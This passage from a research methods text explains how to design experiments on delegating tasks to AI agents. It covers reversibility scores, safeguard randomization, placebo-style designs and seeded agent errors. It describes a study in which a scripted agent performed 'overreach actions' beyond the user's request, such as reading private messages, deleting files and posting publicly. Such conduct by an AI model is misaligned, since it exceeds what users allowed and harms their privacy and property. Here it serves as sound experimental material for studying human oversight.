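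The draft had three levels of reversibility, and the workshops expanded them to five. The user can undo some actions in one step, such as switching to dark mode, and others in several steps, such as deleting an account that can be restored after proving ownership. Some actions can be undone only before a deadline, as when a messaging app lets people retract a message for two minutes. For others, reversibility depends on the stage. A customer can cancel an order before it ships but has to return it afterward. The last level covers actions that the user can't undo without outside help, such as deleting an account that only customer service can restore.

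Zhang and colleagues distinguish three results of undoing an action: a full return to the earlier state, a return that leaves traces (such as an entry in a document's edit history), and a return that has new side effects (such as a cancellation email).

This classification is a good checklist for describing tasks, but its reversibility levels can't serve as scores because they don't form a scale. An action whose reversibility depends on the stage is neither more nor less reversible than one with a deadline. The classification also has no level for effects that nobody can undo. Zhang and colleagues instead discuss information that others cannot unsee as part of an action's impact on other people.

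Other schemes differ on how to classify sending an email, the main task in the running example. Zhai and colleagues classify a sent email as "compensable" because the sender can follow it with a correction. Waghmare and Sufi classify content that reaches outsiders as irreversible even if the sender can delete the message. Both positions are reasonable, depending on the error. A correction is enough if the email gave the wrong delivery date, but it can't undo the disclosure if the email gave one customer's details to another. The researcher therefore has to decide which kind of error the agent will make before anyone can score the task.

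### Scoring the tasks

The following scale adapts the five classes of Waghmare and Sufi to laboratory tasks.

| Score | Effect of the planned error |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing changes outside the agent |
| 1 | The user can restore the earlier state alone, at no real cost and at any time |
| 2 | The user can restore it alone, but only at a cost or before a deadline |
| 3 | Restoring it takes another person or an organization |
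| 4 | Nobody can restore it |

In the running example, the agent's filing error puts an invoice in another client's folder. This error scores 1 if only staff can open the folders. It scores 4 if clients can open their own folders, because the wrong client may already have read the invoice.

At least three raters who don't know the hypothesis score each task independently. They read a one-page description of what the agent changes, what goes wrong, who can see it and which recovery tools exist. Then they answer four questions: can anyone undo the error, who can, what does it cost and how much time does that person have? A fixed rule turns the answers into a score, so the raters don't have to weigh cost against time.

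The description also has to state when someone tries to undo the error, because errors can become harder to undo over time. Waghmare and Sufi tested this with files that another person had edited after the agent. Restoring the saved copy removed the agent's mistake but also erased the other person's work. The tasks in the running example avoid this problem because no later work builds on them.

If a task has several effects, the one that is hardest to undo should determine the score, because an average can mislead. For example, Zhai and colleagues define a task's reversibility ratio as the share of its available tools that either change nothing or have effects the agent can undo exactly. A task with nine lookup tools and one tool for sending email would have a ratio of 0.9, even though sending email is the only action that can go badly wrong.

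The researcher should calculate agreement from the raters' first answers, before any discussion. The simplest measure is the percentage of identical scores. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, two trained annotators chose the same reversibility level for only 55.5 percent of actions, compared with 95 percent for the overall level of impact. Percentages overstate agreement because raters sometimes match by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

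κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e the agreement expected by chance. If the annotators had used all five reversibility levels equally often, p_e would be 0.2 and kappa would be 0.44. If they favored some levels, chance agreement would probably be higher and kappa lower. For three or more raters and ordered scores, Krippendorff's alpha is more suitable because it can treat a disagreement between 1 and 4 as worse than one between 3 and 4.

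Annotators can agree closely on related judgments. Three annotators who independently labeled 120 tools for Yan reached an alpha of 0.88 for the type of action and a kappa of 0.89 for data sensitivity and for whether the action affects others. They did not rate reversibility, which seems to be harder. Sufi reviewed 148 of the draft labels in his own project and ended up with the same class for 50.7 percent of them. He mostly approved ratings that an AI had proposed, so this was not an independent test. Some mismatches came from different assumptions about who might have seen a change and who could reverse it, and a good task description settles both.

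Participants may see the tasks differently from the raters. Someone who thinks an apology fixes a misdirected email isn't knowingly taking a risk by letting an agent send email. A separate group from the same population should therefore score the tasks before the main experiment. The participants themselves should score them only after the last round, because scoring them earlier would draw attention to irreversibility. If their scores differ greatly from the raters', the researcher should rewrite the task or at least repeat the analysis with the participants' scores.

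### Inherent and residual scores for three task pairs

The experiment measures risk taking by the irreversibility of the tasks participants delegate, and an undo feature changes that irreversibility. If participants can recall an email, delegating it is less risky, and a researcher who scores it as reversible will conclude that they chose a safe task. Every task therefore needs one score for its irreversibility without the undo feature (inherent irreversibility) and another for its irreversibility with it (residual irreversibility).

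Waghmare and Sufi make a similar distinction in their software. An agent's edit to a private file can move to a more reversible class if the system first saves a copy. If the save fails, the edit returns to its original class.

The inherent score depends on which recovery features the computer has without the safeguard. Waghmare and Sufi typed text into a plain text box in a browser, closed the tab without saving and reopened it. The text came back in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. The researcher therefore has to decide which recovery features, such as a recycle bin, both groups have, and include them in the inherent score. Only features that the safeguard adds can lower the residual score.

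The table gives three pairs for the running example and the planned error in each task. Besides the checker, it shows a different safeguard, an undo window that holds outgoing emails and keeps copies of changed files so that users can reverse any action for ten minutes.

| Pair | Task and planned error | Others see it | Inherent score | Residual score with checker | Residual score with undo window |
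|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sort invoices into staff-only folders; one goes in the wrong folder | No | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | Email a customer about an order; the email goes to another customer | Yes | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | Label projects on a shared board; one gets the wrong label | Yes | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | Merge duplicate customer records without a backup; two different customers become one | No | 4 | 4 | 2 |
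| 3 | Move old photos to an archive; a current photo goes with them | No | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | Erase old photos without a backup; a current photo goes with them | No | 4 | 4 | 2 |

The raters should arrive at these scores, and the researcher should drop any pair whose ratings don't match. The checker doesn't change the scores because an error that gets past it is as hard to undo as before. The undo window lowers the irreversible tasks' scores from 4 to 2, but not to 1, because the user has to notice the error within ten minutes.

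Visibility varies separately from irreversibility across the pairs. Other people see the irreversible task in the first pair, the reversible task in the second, and neither task in the third. If the checker changed choices only in the first pair, visibility would be a more likely explanation than irreversibility.

Ten rounds need at least ten pairs, and more would be better, because an unusual task can distort the results. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* showed each survey respondent one scenario, drawn at random from five, for each of nine areas of life and work, which covered many tasks without tiring anyone. A delegation experiment could similarly draw ten pairs for each participant from a pool of 30.

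### Measuring what participants delegate

The main measure is the mean inherent irreversibility of the tasks a participant delegates:

D = (1/n) Σ s,

where *n* is the number of delegated tasks, *s* is a task's inherent score and the sum runs over the delegated tasks. In the running example, *n* is always ten and the scores are always 1 or 4. A participant who delegates four irreversible tasks has a *D* of (4 × 4 + 6 × 1)/10 = 2.2, and one who delegates six has a *D* of 2.8.

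With only two possible scores, *D* carries the same information as the number of irreversible tasks. Using two scores also avoids the assumption, built into averaging, that the step from 1 to 2 equals the step from 3 to 4. A menu that uses the whole scale would need that assumption, so the researcher should also report how many tasks participants delegated at each score.

Suppose participants without the undo window delegate four irreversible tasks and participants with it delegate six. Mean inherent irreversibility rises from 2.2 to 2.8, which correctly shows that the second group chose tasks harder to undo. If the researcher used residual scores instead, the mean would fall from 2.2 to 1.6, and the undo window would seem to have made people more cautious. Even if both groups chose the same tasks, the residual mean would fall from 2.2 to 1.4. Residual scores are useful for estimating *L*,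 the loss that nobody can recover, but they can't measure risk taking.

**Forced choice.** Participants pick one task from each pair, as in the running example, so *D* always covers the same number of tasks. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions (2026)* used a related method to measure demand for AI advice, asking participants whether they wanted to talk to a chatbot about the current task or save the conversation for their tenth and last task. It carried out one of these choices for a random 1 percent of participants. The running example carries out every choice, which gives participants a stronger reason to take each one seriously.

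**Free choice.** Participants see all 20 tasks and delegate as many as they like. This is closer to how people use agents and can reveal whether a safeguard makes them delegate more of everything, but the researcher has to report the number of irreversible tasks delegated as well as *D*. Someone who delegates only two emails has a *D* of 4, while someone who delegates all 20 tasks has a *D* of 2.5, despite exposing ten irreversible tasks to the agent's errors instead of two. *D* is undefined for someone who delegates nothing.

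**Stated price.** Participants state the most they would pay to have the agent do a task. In the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak method, the computer then draws a random price. If the bid is at least that high, the participant pays the random price and the agent does the task. Otherwise, the participant does it by hand. Honest bids are best because the bid determines only whether the participant buys, not the price. For example, someone who values the agent's help at 30 cents may have to pay 35 if they bid 40, and may miss a chance to buy it for 25 if they bid 20.

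*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty (2026)* used this method to sell access to an AI tool. Participants bid from a fixed budget for the chance to use the tool and earn 50 cents if they succeeded at the task. Bids are less informative when participants don't have to pay them. In *Artificial Aesthetics (2026)*, participants bid up to $15 for access to their preferred language model, but the researchers did not carry out the purchases, so the paper treats the bids as hypothetical or only weakly incentivized.

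Researchers can measure how much irreversibility discourages delegation by comparing what a participant would pay to delegate a reversible task and an irreversible one. A participant might pay 40 cents to delegate the filing but only 25 cents to delegate the irreversible email, a discount of 15 cents. If participants with the checker bid 40 and 34 cents on average, their discount is only 6 cents. Prices can reveal changes too small to alter a choice between two tasks. But the method takes longer to explain, and participants who bid low mostly do the tasks by hand, so the researcher learns little about how carefully they would have checked the agent's work.

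## Randomizing the safeguard

Once the researcher has matched the tasks and held the agent's errors constant, only the safeguard should differ between participants. But a safeguard usually comes with an explanation, which can also affect how much harm occurs. An experiment that compares participants who get a checker and an explanation of it with participants who get neither measures only the combined effect of the two.

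### What each safeguard changes

The table lists six safeguards that a researcher can assign and the term of the harm formula that each one changes directly: *c* (errors stopped), *v* (errors caught by the participant) or *L* (unrecoverable loss). The last column shows whether the safeguard can work for participants who have never heard of it.

| Safeguard | What it does | Term it changes | Can work unmentioned |
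|---|---|---|---|
| Approval prompt | Holds each action until the participant allows it | *v* rises if the participant looks | No |
| Trial run in a sandbox | Runs the task on a copy of the data and shows the result | *v* rises if errors become easier to see | No |
| Undo window | Lets the participant reverse an action for a limited time | *L* falls for errors noticed in time | No |
| Automatic checker | Blocks actions that it classifies as wrong | *c* rises | Yes |
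| Spending cap | Blocks purchases above a limit | *c* rises for expensive errors | Yes |
| Refund | Repays the participant after a loss | None, if *L* counts everyone's losses | Yes |

The running example includes an approval step, because participants review every result before releasing it. To test approval prompts, the researcher would remove that step for half of the participants. Those participants could not catch a wrong email before it went out, so *v* would be 0 and four delegated emails would have an expected harm of 4 × 0.1 = 0.40. With the prompt, participants who catch half of the errors have an expected harm of 0.20. If an undo window lets them notice and reverse 40 percent of the errors they missed, the average *L* falls from 1 to 0.6 and expected harm falls to 0.12.

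A spending cap is harder to fit into the formula because it stops only the expensive errors. Suppose the agent's wrong purchases cost $10 or $50, equally often. A $20 cap stops half of them but lowers the average loss from $30 to $5, a reduction of 83 percent. The researcher has to calculate the loss for each error separately instead of multiplying an average *c* by an average *L*.

A refund moves the participant's loss to whoever pays the refund. If the agent sends one customer's details to another, repaying the participant's lost bonus doesn't restore anyone's privacy. A refund can't directly reduce this kind of harm, but it can increase it by giving the participant less reason to check the agent's work. This makes a refund useful in an experiment, because the researcher can truthfully promise participants protection from a personal loss and see how they respond.

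The formula also treats a stopped error as harmless, which isn't always realistic. Bhatia and Neuman describe an agent that pays a holding deposit on an apartment and then receives an excessive request for the user's personal data. A security monitor correctly halts the process, but the user loses the deposit. In the running example, each task has only one step that matters, so a stop leaves nothing half-finished.

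Real checkers also stop some correct actions. Yan built a program that uses a language model to sort an agent's tools by what they can do, and simulated a rule that forbids one kind of action. The program missed 14 percent of the tools the rule should have covered and wrongly stopped 4 percent of the others. Sending uncertain cases to the user reduced the misses to 11 percent but raised the false alarms to 7 percent. The checker in the running example has no false alarms, which keeps the arithmetic simple but probably makes it less annoying than a real one.

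### Separating the checker from the belief in it

To separate what the checker does from what people believe it does, the researcher makes two independent random draws. One decides whether the participant reads a description of the checker, and the other decides whether the checker works. The resulting 2 × 2 design has four groups, or arms. In the running example, participants who read the description delegate six irreversible tasks instead of four and catch 30 percent of errors instead of 50 percent. The expected harm in each arm is then:

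| | Checker idle | Checker working |
|---|---|---|
| Not described | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Described | 0.42 | 0.21 |

The difference across a row is the direct effect of the checker, because beliefs stay the same. It is 0.10 − 0.20 = −0.10 for participants who haven't read about the checker and 0.21 − 0.42 = −0.21 for those who have. The difference down a column is the behavioral effect of the description. It is 0.42 − 0.20 = +0.22 when the checker is idle and 0.21 − 0.10 = +0.11 when it works.

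Each effect has two sizes because the checker halves whatever harm there is, and it has more errors to stop when participants are careless. The difference between the two direct effects, −0.21 − (−0.10) = −0.11, is the *interaction*. Adding the direct effect without a description to the behavioral effect with an idle checker would give −0.10 + 0.22 = +0.12, but the actual difference between the arm with both and the arm with neither is only +0.01.

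The earlier breakdown, −0.10 from the checker and +0.11 from behavior, avoids the mistake by taking the changes in order, first switching on the checker and then describing it. This order suits the question of how much of the engineering benefit people cancel, because it measures their response to a working checker. Using ratios also avoids the mistake. The checker multiplies harm by 0.5 and the description multiplies it by 2.1, so together they multiply it by 1.05 in either order. An analysis of ratios would find no interaction here, so the researcher should choose the scale before collecting data.

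Medical researchers developed this layout as the *balanced placebo design*. Ordinary drug trials subtract the placebo group's result from the drug group's. According to *How Instructions, Learning, and Expectations Shape Pain and Neurobiological Responses*, this gives the wrong answer if a drug works differently when people believe they are taking it. Researchers can test for this by varying what people are told independently of whether they receive the drug.

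The design also requires changing the session in the running example, where the round now closes as soon as the checker stops an error. Participants who had read about the checker would see it act in one arm but never in the other, and those who hadn't would wonder why a round had ended early. The two-second check can stay where it is, but its verdict should take effect only after the participant releases the result. The screen shows the same closing message whether or not the email went out, and participants learn about any losses after the tenth round.

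Only some safeguards fit this design, depending on the property in the last column of the first table. Participants can't answer a hidden approval prompt or use an undo button they don't know about. They would also discover that an idle version of either was fake the first time they pressed a button and nothing happened. Checkers, caps and refunds can be used in all four cells because they work without any action from the participant.

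### Can a description alone change behavior?

In several experiments, researchers have told participants about a technology that did nothing. Kosch, Welsch and colleagues gave word puzzles to 369 people in one experiment and 100 in another for *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (2022). No AI was involved, but participants who believed that one was adapting the puzzles to them expected to do better, and still thought so afterward.

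*The placebo effect of human augmentation* (Villa, Kosch and colleagues, 2023) comes closer to the idle checker because it measured risk taking. Thirty people played a card game in which each card they turned over could bring a win or a loss. In one condition, the researchers told them that a device was playing an inaudible sound that improved their thinking, and in the other, that the device was off. It never played anything, but participants took more risks with the supposedly active device if it had raised their expectations. The researchers did not assign those expectations at random, so people who believed the story may have differed from the rest in other ways. The researchers also described the device as improving thinking rather than protecting against mistakes, and someone who feels more skilled may take risks for different reasons than someone who feels safe.

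A description can also fail to change what people expect. Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023), in *AI enhances our performance*, had 64 people tell similar letters apart, with and without an AI supposedly adjusting the pace. In fact, there was no AI. Half of the participants read that the system had improved earlier users' performance, and the rest read that it was unreliable and had made performance worse. Both groups expected to do better with it. Whichever description they had read, participants responded slightly faster when they thought it was on (604 milliseconds compared with 611). If people assume that any AI product has good protections, a researcher may find it equally hard to convince them that an agent has none.

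### Avoiding a false promise

In the idle arm, participants read that there is a checker, but it doesn't work. *Deception in Research on the Placebo Effect* notes that the balanced placebo design deceives people in two of its four arms, since some expect a drug and get a placebo while others expect a placebo and get a drug. The running example is less deceptive because participants in the arm with the unmentioned checker lack a piece of information but read nothing false. But participants in the idle arm may lose money because they relied on the researcher's promise. At a minimum, the researcher should repay such losses, explain the deception afterward and ask again for permission to use the data, as Kloft and colleagues did.

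With a silent checker, the researcher can get all four numbers from two truthful arms and doesn't need to run the idle arm. The software records every wrong email that participants release, including those that the checker then stops. In the arm with a described, working checker, participants release an average of 0.42 wrong emails, of which 0.21 go out. The 0.42 is also the harm that an idle checker would have allowed, because participants would have seen the same screen. Similarly, the researcher can calculate what a hidden checker would have stopped in the arm with neither a description nor a checker.

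This calculation fails if the checker reports what it stops. Participants who see it catch an error may trust it more and delegate differently in the next round, so their choices no longer show what they would have done with an idle checker.

*Announcing a probability* keeps participants uncertain about whether the checker is on without lying to them. Chassang, Snowberg and colleagues (2015), in *Accounting for Behavior in Treatment Effects*, propose this for medical trials. The researcher randomly assigns each participant a high or low chance of treatment, tells them the chance, and then uses those odds to decide whether they are treated. In the running example, the researcher could tell half of the participants that the checker is on in 90 percent of sessions like theirs, and tell the other half 10 percent.

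If *Y* is the average harm in a group, the effects are:

Direct effect = *Y*(on, 10%) − *Y*(off, 10%)

Behavioral effect = *Y*(off, 90%) − *Y*(off, 10%)

Interaction = [*Y*(on, 90%) − *Y*(off, 90%)] − [*Y*(on, 10%) − *Y*(off, 10%)]

Suppose that harm with the checker off rises linearly with the announced chance, from 0.20 at 0 percent to 0.42 at 100 percent. Harm is then about 0.22 in the 10 percent group and 0.40 in the 90 percent group. The behavioral effect is 0.18, or four-fifths of the 0.22 that a flat promise would produce. With chances of 25 and 75 percent, the effect would be only 0.11.

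More extreme odds produce a larger contrast but leave few participants in some cells. Of 100 participants in the 90 percent group, only about ten would have the checker off. Small cells matter less for measuring delegation and checking than for measuring harm. Since participants can't tell whether a silent checker is on, the researcher can compare the choices of everyone in the 90 percent group with those of everyone in the 10 percent group.

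It is uncertain whether announced odds change behavior enough. Chassang and colleagues compared six antidepressant trials that gave participants either a 50 percent or a 65 to 70 percent chance of getting the drug. The three trials with the higher chance each had a lower dropout rate than any of the other three. The researchers put the probability of this split at 1 in 64 by treating each trial as an independent coin toss around the median dropout rate. But if the median comes from the same six trials, exactly three must lie above it, and the probability is 1 in 20. Chassang and colleagues call their evidence suggestive, and nobody had randomized the treatment odds across trials.

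A user of a real product also knows that it has a checker, whereas a participant who reads "90 percent" may keep checking in case there isn't one. The method may therefore understate risk compensation, while the two truthful arms measure the response to a definite promise.

Trials of drugs that prevent HIV infection faced a similar choice. Dunn and Glidden (2015), in *Statistical issues in trials of preexposure prophylaxis*, explain that a standard placebo-controlled trial can't reveal risk compensation, because participants don't know whether they are getting the drug. The PROUD trial instead gave the drug openly to 275 men immediately and to 269 a year later. After a year, the groups reported similar numbers of sexual partners, although there was marginal evidence that more men given the drug had unprotected receptive sex with ten or more partners. Doctors diagnosed bacterial infections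 in 57 percent of the men given the drug and 50 percent of those waiting for it, but the difference disappeared after adjustment for how often the men had been tested.

Many men in PROUD never completed their monthly questionnaires and daily diaries, and the data from those who did were self-reported. *Effect of pre-exposure prophylaxis on risky sexual behaviour of female sex workers*, a randomized trial in Dakar, found no increase in unprotected sex but also relied on self-reports. In a delegation experiment, the software records each choice and inspection directly, so an open comparison can be much more informative.

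### Three permission designs compared

Yan's August 2026 experiment shows what can go wrong when the safeguard is a whole permission system. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in the software industry, supervised an agent through a simulated day of emails, a trip to the airport and travel planning. Of the agent's 18 scripted actions, 11 were necessary for the assigned tasks. The other seven, called *overreach actions*, went beyond what the user had asked for: calling the airport, buying travel insurance for $12, buying a lounge pass for $25, permanently deleting an old timesheet, reading bank transactions, reading private messages, and posting publicly that the user was traveling.

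Participants supervised the agent under one of three designs:

- **Approve everything.** The participant allowed or denied each of the 18 actions.
- **Automatic review.** A language model had sorted the actions before the study. Eight ran automatically, and the participant decided on the other ten, which included all seven overreach actions.
- **Standing rules.** Before the day began, the participant set one rule each for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information. The options were "allow", "ask" and "never". Five harmless actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

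| | Approve everything | Automatic review | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per participant | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Intervention time, including rule setup | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |
| Approvals among prompts for overreach | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

Participants who wrote their own rules blocked the least overreach. After adjustment for the action and its order, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less than those who approved everything (95 percent interval: 8.1 to 32.1) and 14.5 points less than those with automatic review (3.2 to 25.8). Only the first difference remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The rules reduced the number of prompts but did not clearly save time. The adjusted estimate was 12.9 seconds saved compared with approving everything, with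 an interval from 46.3 seconds saved to 20.6 seconds lost.

The rules offered little protection because participants mostly chose not to decide in advance. They set 114 of 140 rules to "ask", 16 to "never" and 10 to "allow". Both actions involving private information were overreach, so "never" would have blocked them without interfering with any necessary action. Even so, 23 of 35 participants chose "ask" for that category, which is understandable because they didn't know what the agent would try to do.

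These participants faced 245 overreach actions, of which 199 led to a prompt. Participants approved 133 and denied 66. Another 15 ran automatically under "allow" rules, and "never" rules blocked the remaining 31.

The automatic review shows how little a test of the safeguard alone can reveal. The model flagged every overreach action, so it would have earned a perfect score in such a test. But participants made the final decision, and they approved almost half of the flagged actions.

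The *unsafe approval rate* is the share of harmful proposed actions that participants approve. The last row of the table measures it only if every overreach action was harmful. At least 84 percent of participants in each group approved the call to the airport when asked, and many probably considered it helpful. The pattern holds without that action, with rates of 32, 40 and 61 percent.

Several features changed at once. Compared with participants who approved everything, those with standing rules read an extra page, made four decisions beforehand, saw fewer prompts and watched some actions run automatically. Any of these could have made them more permissive. They may have felt that writing the rules had already taken care of safety, or paid less attention once some actions no longer needed their approval. Yan acknowledges that the experiment compares complete designs. That comparison is enough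 for a company choosing between three products, but it doesn't show which feature to change.

A researcher could isolate the effect of applying the rules by having all participants write them, then randomly assigning whether the system follows the rules or asks about every action. Participants would learn their assignment before the day begins. Both groups would have done the same reading and made the same advance decisions. Adding a group that writes no rules would let the researcher measure the effect of writing them.

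The first 100 people received their designs at random, and 94 remained after exclusions. Of these, 16 had standing rules, compared with 34 and 44 in the other two groups. Yan then recruited more people for the standing-rules group only, so 19 of the final 35 people in that group had no chance of getting another design. If later recruits differ from earlier ones, perhaps because they sign up on another day, the comparison mixes that difference with the effect of the rules.

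Repeating the analysis with the first 94 participants gave similar results. Standing rules blocked 25.0 points less overreach than approving everything (9.8 to 40.2) and 19.0 points less than automatic review (4.4 to 33.5). The late recruits therefore didn't create the effect and, if anything, made it look smaller.

The uneven split before the extra recruitment may be the bigger problem. If the three designs were equally likely, chance would produce such a split less than 3 percent of the time, even if all six excluded people had been in the smallest group. The odds may have been unequal. Some people may also have quit while setting up their rules, and they would be missing from the counts, which cover only completed sessions. If impatient people quit one group more often than the others, random assignment no longer makes the groups comparable. A researcher should record the assignment as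 soon as the program makes it and report how many people in each group started and finished. If one group turns out too small, the program can assign new participants to it more often while still sending some to the others. The analysis can then compare people recruited in the same period.

**Participants' own rules selected the prompts.** The approval rates of 66.8 and 40.3 percent come from different sets of prompts, so the 26-point gap doesn't measure a difference in how people respond to the same question. Participants who had to approve everything saw all seven overreach actions, while those with standing rules saw only the actions they had set to "ask". Actions set to "never" produced no prompts, and the participants who chose that setting probably would have denied most of them. This is post-treatment selection, a bias that arises when researchers compare only cases that the treatment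 helped to select.

The effect is clearest for the private messages. Among participants with standing rules, 17 of the 23 who saw this prompt approved it (74 percent), compared with 35 percent of those who were asked to approve every action. Ten others had already blocked the action with a "never" rule, and two had allowed it, so the agent read the messages of 19 of the 35 participants with standing rules (54 percent). Counting all 35 reduces the difference between the designs from 39 percentage points to 19.

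Of all overreach actions, regardless of how the rules handled them, 60.4 percent were executed under standing rules and 40.3 percent when every action needed the participant's approval. This 20-point difference doesn't depend on which prompts participants saw. Yan uses this count for the main comparison and calls the comparison of approval rates exploratory.

### Equal messages and equal time

The running example avoids most of these problems because its arms differ only in a short message and a hidden switch. The message still needs a counterpart for participants who don't read about the checker. Without one, they would start sooner and have less to read, and a later difference could come from fatigue or from the attention that any announced feature attracts. Suitable texts of equal length would be:

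| Participants who read about the checker | Participants who don't |
|---|---|
| The agent makes mistakes in some tasks. A checker examines each result before it takes effect. It stops about half of the agent's mistakes. You do not need to do anything to use it. | The agent makes mistakes in some tasks. A timer counts down before each result takes effect. It shows how much of the time remains. You do not need to do anything to use it. |

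Both texts mention the agent's mistakes. If only the first text mentioned them, it would warn participants as well as reassure them, and the warning could hide part of the risk compensation. The timer is real and runs during the two-second check in every session. A log or a backup would be a poor substitute for the timer because participants might see it as protection.

The first message also states how many mistakes the checker stops, because a vague promise might barely change behavior. An earlier HIV trial found no risk compensation, but Dunn and Glidden point out that nobody knew at the time how well the drug worked.

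Participants may spend different amounts of time on the two messages even if the wording is matched, so the program should show either message for 20 seconds before the button to continue appears. If a safeguard needs a setup step, as the standing rules did, participants without the safeguard need a task of similar length and effort, such as choosing how the agent should format their emails.

### Manipulation checks

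A *manipulation check* measures whether participants noticed and believed what the researcher told them. In the running example, the check has two questions. Before the first round, participants answer a multiple-choice question about the message they just read. After the tenth round, they estimate how many out of 100 wrong actions the system would have stopped without their help. Participants who read about the checker should say about 50. If the others say 40, the message changed their beliefs very little, and the researcher could learn almost nothing about risk compensation from a small difference in delegation.

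The second question has to come before participants learn about their losses. Gevers-Montoro, Muñoz Laguna and colleagues, in *Successful Blinding or Wishful Thinking?*, found signs that patients' earlier response to manual therapy may have influenced their guesses about whether they had received the real treatment. Likewise, someone who has just learned that a wrong email went out may decide there was never a checker. Asking for the estimate before the first round would avoid this but would make people think about protection throughout the session.

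Comprehension questions can change what people believe. In an online follow-up, Kloft and colleagues gave 90 people the negative description of their nonexistent AI. Those who had to answer every question about the text correctly before continuing rated their expected performance with the AI at 4.59 on a seven-point scale (midpoint 4), compared with 5.11 for those who could continue with wrong answers. Every arm therefore needs the same number of questions and the same rule for wrong answers.

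Asking people how safe or in control they feel can't replace either check, or a measure of harm. Yan's participants reported high control in all three groups, but those with standing rules let considerably more overreach through.

Some participants will doubt the message whatever the researcher does. When Kloft and colleagues asked their 64 laboratory participants whether they had believed in the AI, 27 said yes, 27 said partially and 10 said no. The main analysis should keep all participants and measure the effect of *reading about* a checker. Dropping the doubters would leave only trusting people in the group with the checker message but everyone in the other group.

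The researcher can then estimate the effect of *believing* in the checker. Suppose 60 percent of participants believe the message and behave as in the running example, while the rest behave as if they had never read it. With the checker switched off in the calculation, the message raises harm from 0.20 to 0.332, an increase of 0.132. Dividing this by 0.6 gives the effect among believers, 0.22. This is a simple use of instrumental variables. *Using instrumental variables to disentangle treatment and placebo effects* (Chaibub Neto, 2016) applies the method to trials that randomize a treatment and an encouraging conversation separately. The calculation assumes that nobody in the other group believes in a checker and that the message changes behavior only through that belief. A message that also reminded people of the agent's mistakes would violate the second assumption, unless the other group's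 message included the same reminder.

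## Seeding agent errors at a controlled rate

A researcher can learn whether participants catch the agent's errors only if the agent makes some. The one error in the running example is *silent*, meaning participants can find it only by checking. To seed errors, the researcher must decide how many to plant, which kind, where in the session, and how hard they should be to spot.

### How many errors

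The simplest way to get a 10 percent error rate is an independent draw in every round. The program picks a random number between 0 and 1, and the agent fails if the number is below 0.1. The chance of exactly *k* errors in ten rounds is then

P(k) = C(10, k) × 0.1^k × 0.9^(10 − k),

where C(10, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* rounds out of ten. The alternative is a fixed count, in which every participant gets one error and chance decides only the round.

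| Errors in the session | Independent draws at 10 percent | Fixed count of one |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.9% of participants | None |
| One | 38.7% | All |
| Two | 19.4% | None |
| Three or more | 7.0% | None |

When errors are drawn independently, more than a third of participants never encounter one, so they contribute nothing to the estimate of *v*, the chance of catching an error. About 7 percent encounter three or more and probably finish the session with a much lower opinion of the agent. In any one experiment, the checker group may by chance have more of these high-error sessions.

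A fixed count removes this noise. The checker in the running example acts only after the participant releases a result, so everyone in both groups gets exactly one chance to catch an error. Harm becomes less variable too, but by a smaller amount, because it still depends on where the error falls and whether the participant notices it. With a fixed count, someone who delegates four irreversible tasks and catches half of the errors suffers a loss with probability 0.2. The variance of harm is then 0.16, compared with 0.19 with independent draws.

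If every participant gets exactly one error, some may guess this and stop checking once they have caught it. The researcher therefore doesn't tell participants in the opening message how many errors the agent makes. If participants know one another, as students often do, the researcher can also give one in ten no errors and another one in ten two errors. This keeps the average at one and makes rumors about the number unreliable.

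### Choosing the rate

Real agents' error rates are a natural guide to how many errors to seed. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) tested 19 language models on documents from 52 fields of work, including accounting, crystallography and music notation. Every edit was reversible. For example, a model split an organization's ledger into one file per expense category and then, in a separate session, merged the files back together. A perfect editor would restore the original ledger, so the researchers could score the damage without writing a model answer. After ten round trips, the three best models had lost or corrupted about 25 percent of the content on average.

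That figure isn't an error rate, because it doesn't show whether the damage came from many small errors or a few large ones. Laban and colleagues therefore counted critical failures, defined as round trips that lower a document's score by at least 10 points out of 100. These accounted for about 80 percent of the damage. The table compares the share of runs with at least one critical failure to the share that independent errors at a 10 percent rate would produce.

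| | After 1 round trip | After 5 | After 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.5% | 26.6% | 38.1% |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 13.7% | 40.4% | 49.7% |
| GPT 5.4 | 13.9% | 42.5% | 55.2% |
| Independent errors at 10 percent | 10.0% | 41.0% | 65.1% |

If one round trip is comparable to one delegated task, an agent that errs once in ten rounds is only a little worse than these models were on demanding edits. But those edits, such as restructuring a ledger, are harder than emailing a customer. The benchmark leaves out edits that a short program could do, and it surrounds each document with irrelevant documents. Error rates also vary by field. Of the 19 models, 17 edited Python code almost without loss, but the best model reached that standard in only 11 of the 52 fields. Measured rates also go out of date quickly, as the average score after 20 edits rose from 14.7 to 71.5 in the 16 months between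 GPT 4o and GPT 5.4. For short office tasks, the realistic rate is probably well below 10 percent by now.

A realistic error rate would give the researcher very few errors to observe. If 200 participants complete ten rounds each, a 1 percent rate produces about 20 errors in total, or ten in each of two groups, which is too few for almost any purpose. A 10 percent rate produces about 200 in total.

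A high error rate, on the other hand, can teach participants to distrust the agent. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* cites an experiment in which people detected more failures when the automation was less reliable, though still fewer than people who did the task by hand. At the other extreme, operators of systems that fail once in ten million hours tend to underestimate the chance of an error, according to *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*.

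People don't always stop using automation after it makes errors, though. Gawron (2019), in *Nothing Can Go Wrong*, reviews experiments by Victor Riley in which students kept a marker on a target while sorting characters into letters and numbers. They could hand the sorting to an automated system that was right either 50 or 90 percent of the time. The share of students who used it did not fall after it failed. In a follow-up with pilots, one third kept using the automation throughout the period when it was failing. These experiments measured use, and people may keep using a system while watching it more closely. In the running example, participants must delegate one task per round, so any distrust would have to appear in which task they choose and how carefully they check.

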